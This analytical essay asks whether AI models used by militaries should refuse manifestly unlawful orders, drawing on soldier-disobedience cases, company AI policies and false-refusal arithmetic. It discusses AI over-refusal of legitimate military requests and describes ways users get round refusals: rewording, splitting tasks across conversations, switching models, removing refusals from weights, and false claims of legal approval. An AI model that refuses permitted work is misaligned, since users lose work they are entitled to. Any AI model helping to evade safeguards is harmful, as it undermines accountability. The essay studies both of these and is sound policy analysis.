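A model trained to refuse can block a request, which Anthropic's contract with the Pentagon could not do. People who want such models often compare them to a soldier who disobeys an atrocious order. But the law requires soldiers to disobey only in extreme cases, and those who have done so often relied on something a model lacks.

### When a soldier must disobey

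In October 1956, on the eve of a war with Egypt, Major Shmuel Melinki ordered his Israeli border police battalion to kill anyone who broke a curfew in a group of Arab villages inside Israel. According to Al-Monitor (2016), the people of Kafr Qasim were in their fields when the curfew was declared and walked home half an hour later, unaware of it. Al-Monitor reports that the police killed 49 of them, while *Missing in Action* (Bassok, 2016) puts the number at 43. Judge Benjamin Halevy held that the order to shoot was manifestly unlawful, and wrote that the illegality of such an order should fly above it like a black flag.

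Many legal systems excuse a soldier who commits a crime under orders, unless the order was manifestly unlawful. The Rome Statute has the same exception. Under its Article 33, reproduced in CJAD's *Manifestly unlawful order*, orders to commit genocide or crimes against humanity are always manifestly unlawful. For war crimes, a court must decide whether the order was manifestly unlawful.

Military personnel have long had a duty to refuse clearly unlawful orders. After the First World War, a German court punished naval officers who had obeyed an order to kill survivors in lifeboats. The Lieber Institute's *In Honor of Yoram Dinstein* quotes the court's reasoning that the officers knew nobody may kill defenceless people and should have refused. In the best-known American case, a court-martial convicted Lieutenant William Calley in 1971 of murdering villagers at My Lai in Vietnam. Calley said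 he was following the orders of his captain, who denied giving them. An article in War on the Rocks explains that this defence failed because American officers swear to defend the constitution, not to obey every order.

In all these cases the victims were defenceless and the killers could see them, and the duty to disobey covers little else. The same article points out that soldiers in combat rarely have time for fine legal distinctions, and that refusing a lawful order is a crime. The Australian Army Research Centre notes that the American military code still allows the death penalty for it in some cases. The duty did not cover the order to bomb the warehouse, and as far as anyone has reported, nobody at Minab was ordered to attack a school. A rule that soldiers or models must refuse manifestly unlawful orders would probably not have saved those children.

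Bassok also separates two tests that courts often treat as one. Under the first, an order is manifestly unlawful if an ordinary person who thought about it would see that it was illegal. Under the second, it must be morally repulsive. From 2002 to 2005, Israeli soldiers could send a Palestinian to his neighbour's door to tell a suspected terrorist to come out, and the army did this hundreds of times before Israel's Supreme Court ruled it illegal. Military lawyers had approved the practice, so a soldier who reasoned about the law would have obeyed, while one who was repelled by sending a bystander towards possible gunfire might have refused.

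Several officers changed Melinki's order before the curfew began, which prevented a larger massacre. Others disobeyed because of what they saw when the villagers came home. In the village of Jaljulia, Captain Levi encouraged his men to disobey. He testified that the order had seemed logical in the briefing room, but that it was different when he saw the people. In another village, Sergeant Lampert passed the order on to his men, then let a fourteen-year-old boy and an old man go home. One judge disagreed, and thought that better roads and more obedient villagers had prevented killings elsewhere. Like Levi at the briefing, a language model that receives such an order as text has no view of the people it would affect.

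### The argument from many hands

The case for refusal by AI models runs roughly as follows:

1. Using force unlawfully on a large scale has required the cooperation of many people, and some of them may refuse.
2. Automation lets a few people do the work without the others.
3. A model can recognise some requests as plainly unlawful.
4. If the model refuses, a named person has to act instead, and the refusal leaves a trace.
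5. Models that do military work should therefore refuse plainly unlawful requests.

*Claude's Constitution*, which Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) wrote to shape how Anthropic trains Claude, includes an argument for refusal. They observe that people who seized power illegitimately have needed the cooperation of soldiers, officials and citizens, and that AI could do the work of all three groups. They want Claude to see itself as one of these "many hands" and to refuse to help with such seizures of power, as a soldier might refuse to fire on peaceful protesters, even if the request comes from Anthropic. Dividing work among many people checks power in this way, but it also hides who was responsible, which is what "many hands" means in arguments about blame.

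The document covers less than this suggests. Anthropic wrote it for its "mainline, general-access" models and acknowledges that some specialised models do not fully fit it. Anthropic does not list those models, but Claude Gov is specialised, so the document is weak evidence of how Claude Gov behaves. The document also deals mainly with illegitimate power, not the conduct of war. Its absolute prohibitions include helping to make weapons capable of mass casualties and helping anyone seize illegitimate military control, but there is no separate absolute ban on helping to attack civilians, which Anthropic leaves to Claude's judgement. The Integrity Institute's *Examining Constitutional AI* describes the document as a tool for training a model, not a source of legal liability.

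OpenAI has made a more direct commitment about war. The *Model Spec* (2025) promises that nobody should use the company's models to facilitate war crimes or mass surveillance, in any deployment. The summary of the August revision in OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) mentions no change to this promise. But the promise is in an overview meant mainly for human readers. The instructions to the model are ranked, with OpenAI's fixed rules first, then the instructions of the business that builds on the model, then those of the user.

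OpenAI is warier than Anthropic of giving a model moral discretion. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that if OpenAI trained models to choose which instructions to obey based on the company's own view of what is good for society, it would be judging morality for a very large number of people. Both companies require their models to always refuse some requests, but Anthropic gives its model more discretion over the rest.

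### How much of a check people were

The history only partly supports the argument. Most of the villages under Melinki's order escaped a massacre, but one did not. Bassok also concedes that people have watched great massacres without flinching.

He also argues that armies had weakened this check well before they used language models. Israeli pilots see their targets on a screen, and several told reporters that they barely knew who the targets were. One person supplies the intelligence, another briefs the pilot and a third fires, and all of them know that a lawyer has cleared the strike. The Israeli military also devised a routine for striking rocket launchers within one minute of a launch, which leaves the person firing no time to judge whether the order is legal.

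Still, a larger staff is more likely to include someone who objects. If each person working on an unlawful operation has a 1 in 1,000 chance of objecting, the chance that at least one objects is 86% with a staff of 2,000 and 2% with the staff of 20 that Maven reportedly made possible. The real difference is probably smaller, because most of the 2,000 would have seen too little of the operation to find anything to object to.

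A model that refuses might restore some of the check an army loses when AI replaces people who could refuse, but copies of one model are a poor substitute for different people. Suppose eight officers receive the same criminal order and each independently has a one in eight chance of obeying. The chance that all eight obey is about one in 17 million. If eight copies of a model receive the same order in the same words, they will tend to give the same answer, so the chance that all eight comply could be close to one in eight. This uniformity could also produce eight refusals, which is an advantage if the training is good, but it gives whoever controls the training control over all eight copies.

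### What a model can recognise

Models usually refuse requests that explicitly ask for a crime. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025) describes a test in which eight models received 322 prompts that asked for violations of the law of war, such as advice on targeting civilians. Most refused more than 90% of the prompts, and the best refused more than 98%. A model that refused 90% would still help with about 32. More importantly, the prompts made no attempt to disguise the crimes, and the paper calls the models' ability to refuse fragile. In Drinkall's simulated crises, by contrast, models picked civilian targets from a list without anyone asking them to commit a crime.

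According to *Towards Responsibly Non-Compliant Machines* (2026), a machine's refusal is justified only if the machine can reason about the command. That reasoning requires the relevant facts, but OpenAI acknowledges that a model rarely has information about a user's full situation or what will happen to its answer. A model cannot determine from a request to count the vehicles in a satellite image whether a strike or a relief convoy will follow.

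People can also divide a task among separate conversations. An officer planning to attack a town's civilians could ask for a population estimate in one, a summary of when the streets are busy in another and a flight schedule in a third. If a model had a 10% chance of refusing each of four such requests, it would refuse at least one of them 34% of the time, and the officer could get that information elsewhere. Anthropic tries to address this by having Claude choose its reply as a policy for everyone who might plausibly send the same message. This helps with suspicious requests but does little about ordinary ones, which hundreds of honest analysts also send.

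An officer may tell the model that a lawyer has approved the target. The model can't check this, and if it dismissed all such claims it would be useless to an honest staff. Anthropic argues that a person who gives false context takes on at least part of the responsibility for any resulting harm. That seems right, and the lie could be valuable evidence if the system saved it.

The claim that models can recognise plainly unlawful requests is true only of a small class of requests, such as a typed order like Melinki's to kill anyone outdoors after a certain hour. It does not cover most of what goes wrong in targeting, where the request is lawful on its face but based on false information.

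### What happens after a refusal

The officers who disobeyed in 1956 could later tell a court what they had heard and why they disobeyed. A model can't testify, so investigators have to rely on the system's log. If an analyst rewords a refused request and the system saves only the final answer, the log won't show the refusal. If the system saves both exchanges, an investigator can see that someone received a refusal and then looked for a way around it, which may be the best evidence of intent in the file.

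The person may also turn to a different model. If an army has three models that each refuse 80% of plainly unlawful requests, and they fail independently, there is a 49% chance that at least one will comply with a given request. An army can also buy a model that refuses less often, or remove most of a model's refusals if it has the weights. Refusal by one supplier's model therefore rarely stops a determined government. It can slow an individual officer, who may have to ask somebody for access to another model.

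The objection that a model that refuses can be replaced is weaker if the aim of refusal is accountability. A human soldier's refusal does not always prevent a killing either, because the commander can order someone else to do it. But the commander must then repeat the order to a second person after hearing an objection. A model's refusal has the same effect only if someone other than the person who typed the request learns of it.

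### Whose judgement the refusal expresses

Thayer holds that the terms of war belong to "those most accountable to the American people", not to companies seeking profit. His objection is stronger when the model itself can refuse. *Artificial Intelligent Disobedience* (2025) points out that when an AI system disobeys, it disobeys its user, not its developer. An officer whose request is refused is therefore subject to a decision that a company's employees made months earlier, about a situation they did not foresee. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, Amodei said in February that Anthropic had never objected to particular military operations. But a model that declines individual requests intervenes in particular operations, even if nobody at the company knows about them.

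The California Law Review essay *Corporations Constituting Intelligence* objects to the comparison with conscience. Society respects conscientious objection by soldiers, doctors and pharmacists because they have genuine moral commitments, and a model probably doesn't. This is a good reason not to defer to a model's refusal as one might to a person's. But it does not defeat the argument from many hands, which is about the consequences of refusal, since a safeguard such as a circuit breaker can prevent harm without having a conscience.

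The objection about elections is much weaker against refusing manifestly unlawful requests than against the limits that Anthropic and the Pentagon fought over, which covered some lawful uses. Winning an election does not authorise a government to order a massacre, and the ban on killing defenceless people already binds every soldier, so a model that refuses to help is not applying a supplier's private values. If a request is part of an attempt to cancel elections, the voters' mandate is a reason to refuse it.

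It has more force where a supplier goes beyond the law, as Anthropic does in holding that Claude's support for checks and balances need not depend on the law requiring them. Anthropic tells Claude to judge whether power is legitimate by asking whether the process is fair, whether courts and elections can check that power, and whether the action is open. It says secrecy is often a warning sign, but nearly every targeting file is secret for ordinary reasons. *Three ways to make Claude’s constitution better* calls the expected behaviour "extremely unclear" when the people giving instructions are illegitimate, which is when the argument from many hands matters most.

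A list of refusals drawn from treaties a state has signed would have a better claim to authority. Anthropic's current document moves away from this approach. A comment from the University of Oxford notes that it never uses the term "human rights", whereas the 2023 version referred to the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. An army's lawyers could write a list of plainly unlawful requests and have an outside inspector test the model against it. Someone in the armed forces would then answer for the refusals. This would fit the principle in *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) that accountability can't pass to machines and military systems must stay within a responsible human chain of command.

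### The arithmetic of false refusals

Suppose that a military staff sends a model 10,000 requests, of which 10 are plainly unlawful. The model refuses 8 of those 10, but also refuses 5% of the 9,990 legitimate requests, or about 500. Only 8 of its roughly 508 refusals, or 1.6%, are correct. These numbers are invented, but most refusals will be wrong in this way whenever plainly unlawful requests are rare. The same problem puts many innocent people on a list of suspected fighters.

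| Legitimate requests refused | False refusals | Share of refusals that are correct |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | about 500 | 1.6% |
| 1% | about 100 | 7.4% |
| 0.1% | about 10 | 44% |

At a 5% false refusal rate, there are 500 false refusals and 8 correct ones, or about 62 to one. If staff get around three of every four correct refusals, by rewording the request or using another model, the refusals stop two crimes, or one for every 250 false refusals. Stopping an atrocity could be worth far more than avoiding 250 small delays, but not all the delays are small. FitzGerald and colleagues point out that soldiers need to understand terrorist tactics to defend against them, and a unit that can't find out how a bomb works may lose a soldier to one. Still, nobody has shown how to reach the zero refusals they want without also losing the 8 correct ones.

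Suppliers differ on whether refusing is a safe default. Anthropic tells Claude never to treat an unhelpful reply as automatically safe. OpenAI's 2025 specification has the model default to inaction when two of its fixed rules conflict. That default is sensible for a chatbot, but inaction can kill people in a command post under missile attack.

False refusals also undermine the correct ones. Staff who find that 98% of refusals are mistakes will learn to reword their requests without thinking, and will do the same after the 8 correct refusals.

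The result changes if the staff itself turns criminal. Suppose a government orders a campaign against its own citizens, and 1,000 of the 10,000 requests are plainly unlawful. At the same rates, the model correctly refuses 800 and wrongly refuses 450, so 64% of its refusals are correct. Refusal is therefore most useful in the situation Anthropic's argument describes, although a government in that situation is also the most likely to replace the model. In an army that generally obeys the law, refusal is mostly a hindrance.

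### Warnings, reasons, second reviewers and logs

A system can take steps between complying and refusing, as people can under the human rule. The Jewish Agency advises Israeli soldiers to question the superior officer and check the facts before refusing. Suppose the model flags the same 508 requests as before but responds more mildly. The times in the table are illustrative.

| Design | What it adds to accountability | What it costs |
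|---|---|---|
| Refuse | Someone must reword the request or do the work another way, and a log can show it | About 500 legitimate requests delayed or abandoned |
| Warn, then comply | The user can't later claim ignorance of the problem | 1.4 hours at 10 seconds each, and users may stop reading |
| Demand a stated reason | A written justification under the user's name | 8.5 hours at a minute each, and reasons may become boilerplate |
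| Pass to a second person | A second named person who can say no | 85 hours at ten minutes each, and delay |
| Record and proceed | Evidence for a later review | No delay, but it stops nothing |

A good warning can help hold people accountable in a way that a bare refusal can't. In the warehouse case, an officer who clicked past a warning about the old entry would be easier to accuse of recklessness than one who never saw its date. But the warning has to be specific and fairly rare. If 98% of warnings are false, the officer's lawyer can argue that any reasonable officer would have ignored it, and senior commanders reportedly approved the Minab school as a target despite a warning about old data. The AI "red team" proposed in War on the Rocks is a more ambitious version of this design and has the same weakness if it objects too often.

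Requiring the officer to give a reason takes little extra effort and gives investigators an explanation in the officer's own words. The requirement's value depends on someone reading a sample of the reasons, because otherwise officers will soon write "military necessity" every time.

Passing the request to a second person adds the most protection, because it restores one of the people that automation removed from the process. *Towards Responsibly Non-Compliant Machines* assumes that the person giving the command can override the machine's objection. If that person can do so alone, the objection is only a warning. A second person outside the first one's chain of command is a better check, particularly if they see the whole operation and not just the flagged request. The 85 hours of review is a lot of work, though it would drop to about 18 if the rate of mistaken flags fell from 5% to 1%.

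A visible refusal shows the user which words to avoid. Silently recording the request and proceeding doesn't have this problem, though it seems like the weakest design. Claude Gov's monitor already works this way. Its risk scores could help an inspector general find the 8 unlawful requests among 508, if the Pentagon keeps the scores and lets the inspector see them.

An army could combine these designs. Suppose its model refuses a request only when the wording leaves almost no doubt that it is unlawful, and so refuses 5 of the 10 unlawful requests and 2 legitimate ones. Five out of seven refusals are correct, so staff have reason to take a refusal seriously. The model flags about 500 other requests, including 3 unlawful ones, for a second person to review, and the system logs everything. The remaining 2 unlawful requests still get through unflagged. This seems better than a model that refuses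 5% of legitimate requests or one that refuses nothing, although no army has published a test of it.

It also needs a rule for emergencies. *Law at the Speed of AI* notes that a military system may have to act without communications and faster than a commander can intervene, so the second person may be out of reach. Commanders would have to decide beforehand what the system should do in that case. Proceeding and keeping a record is easier to defend than waiting when the target is an incoming missile, but a strike on a warehouse can wait ten minutes.
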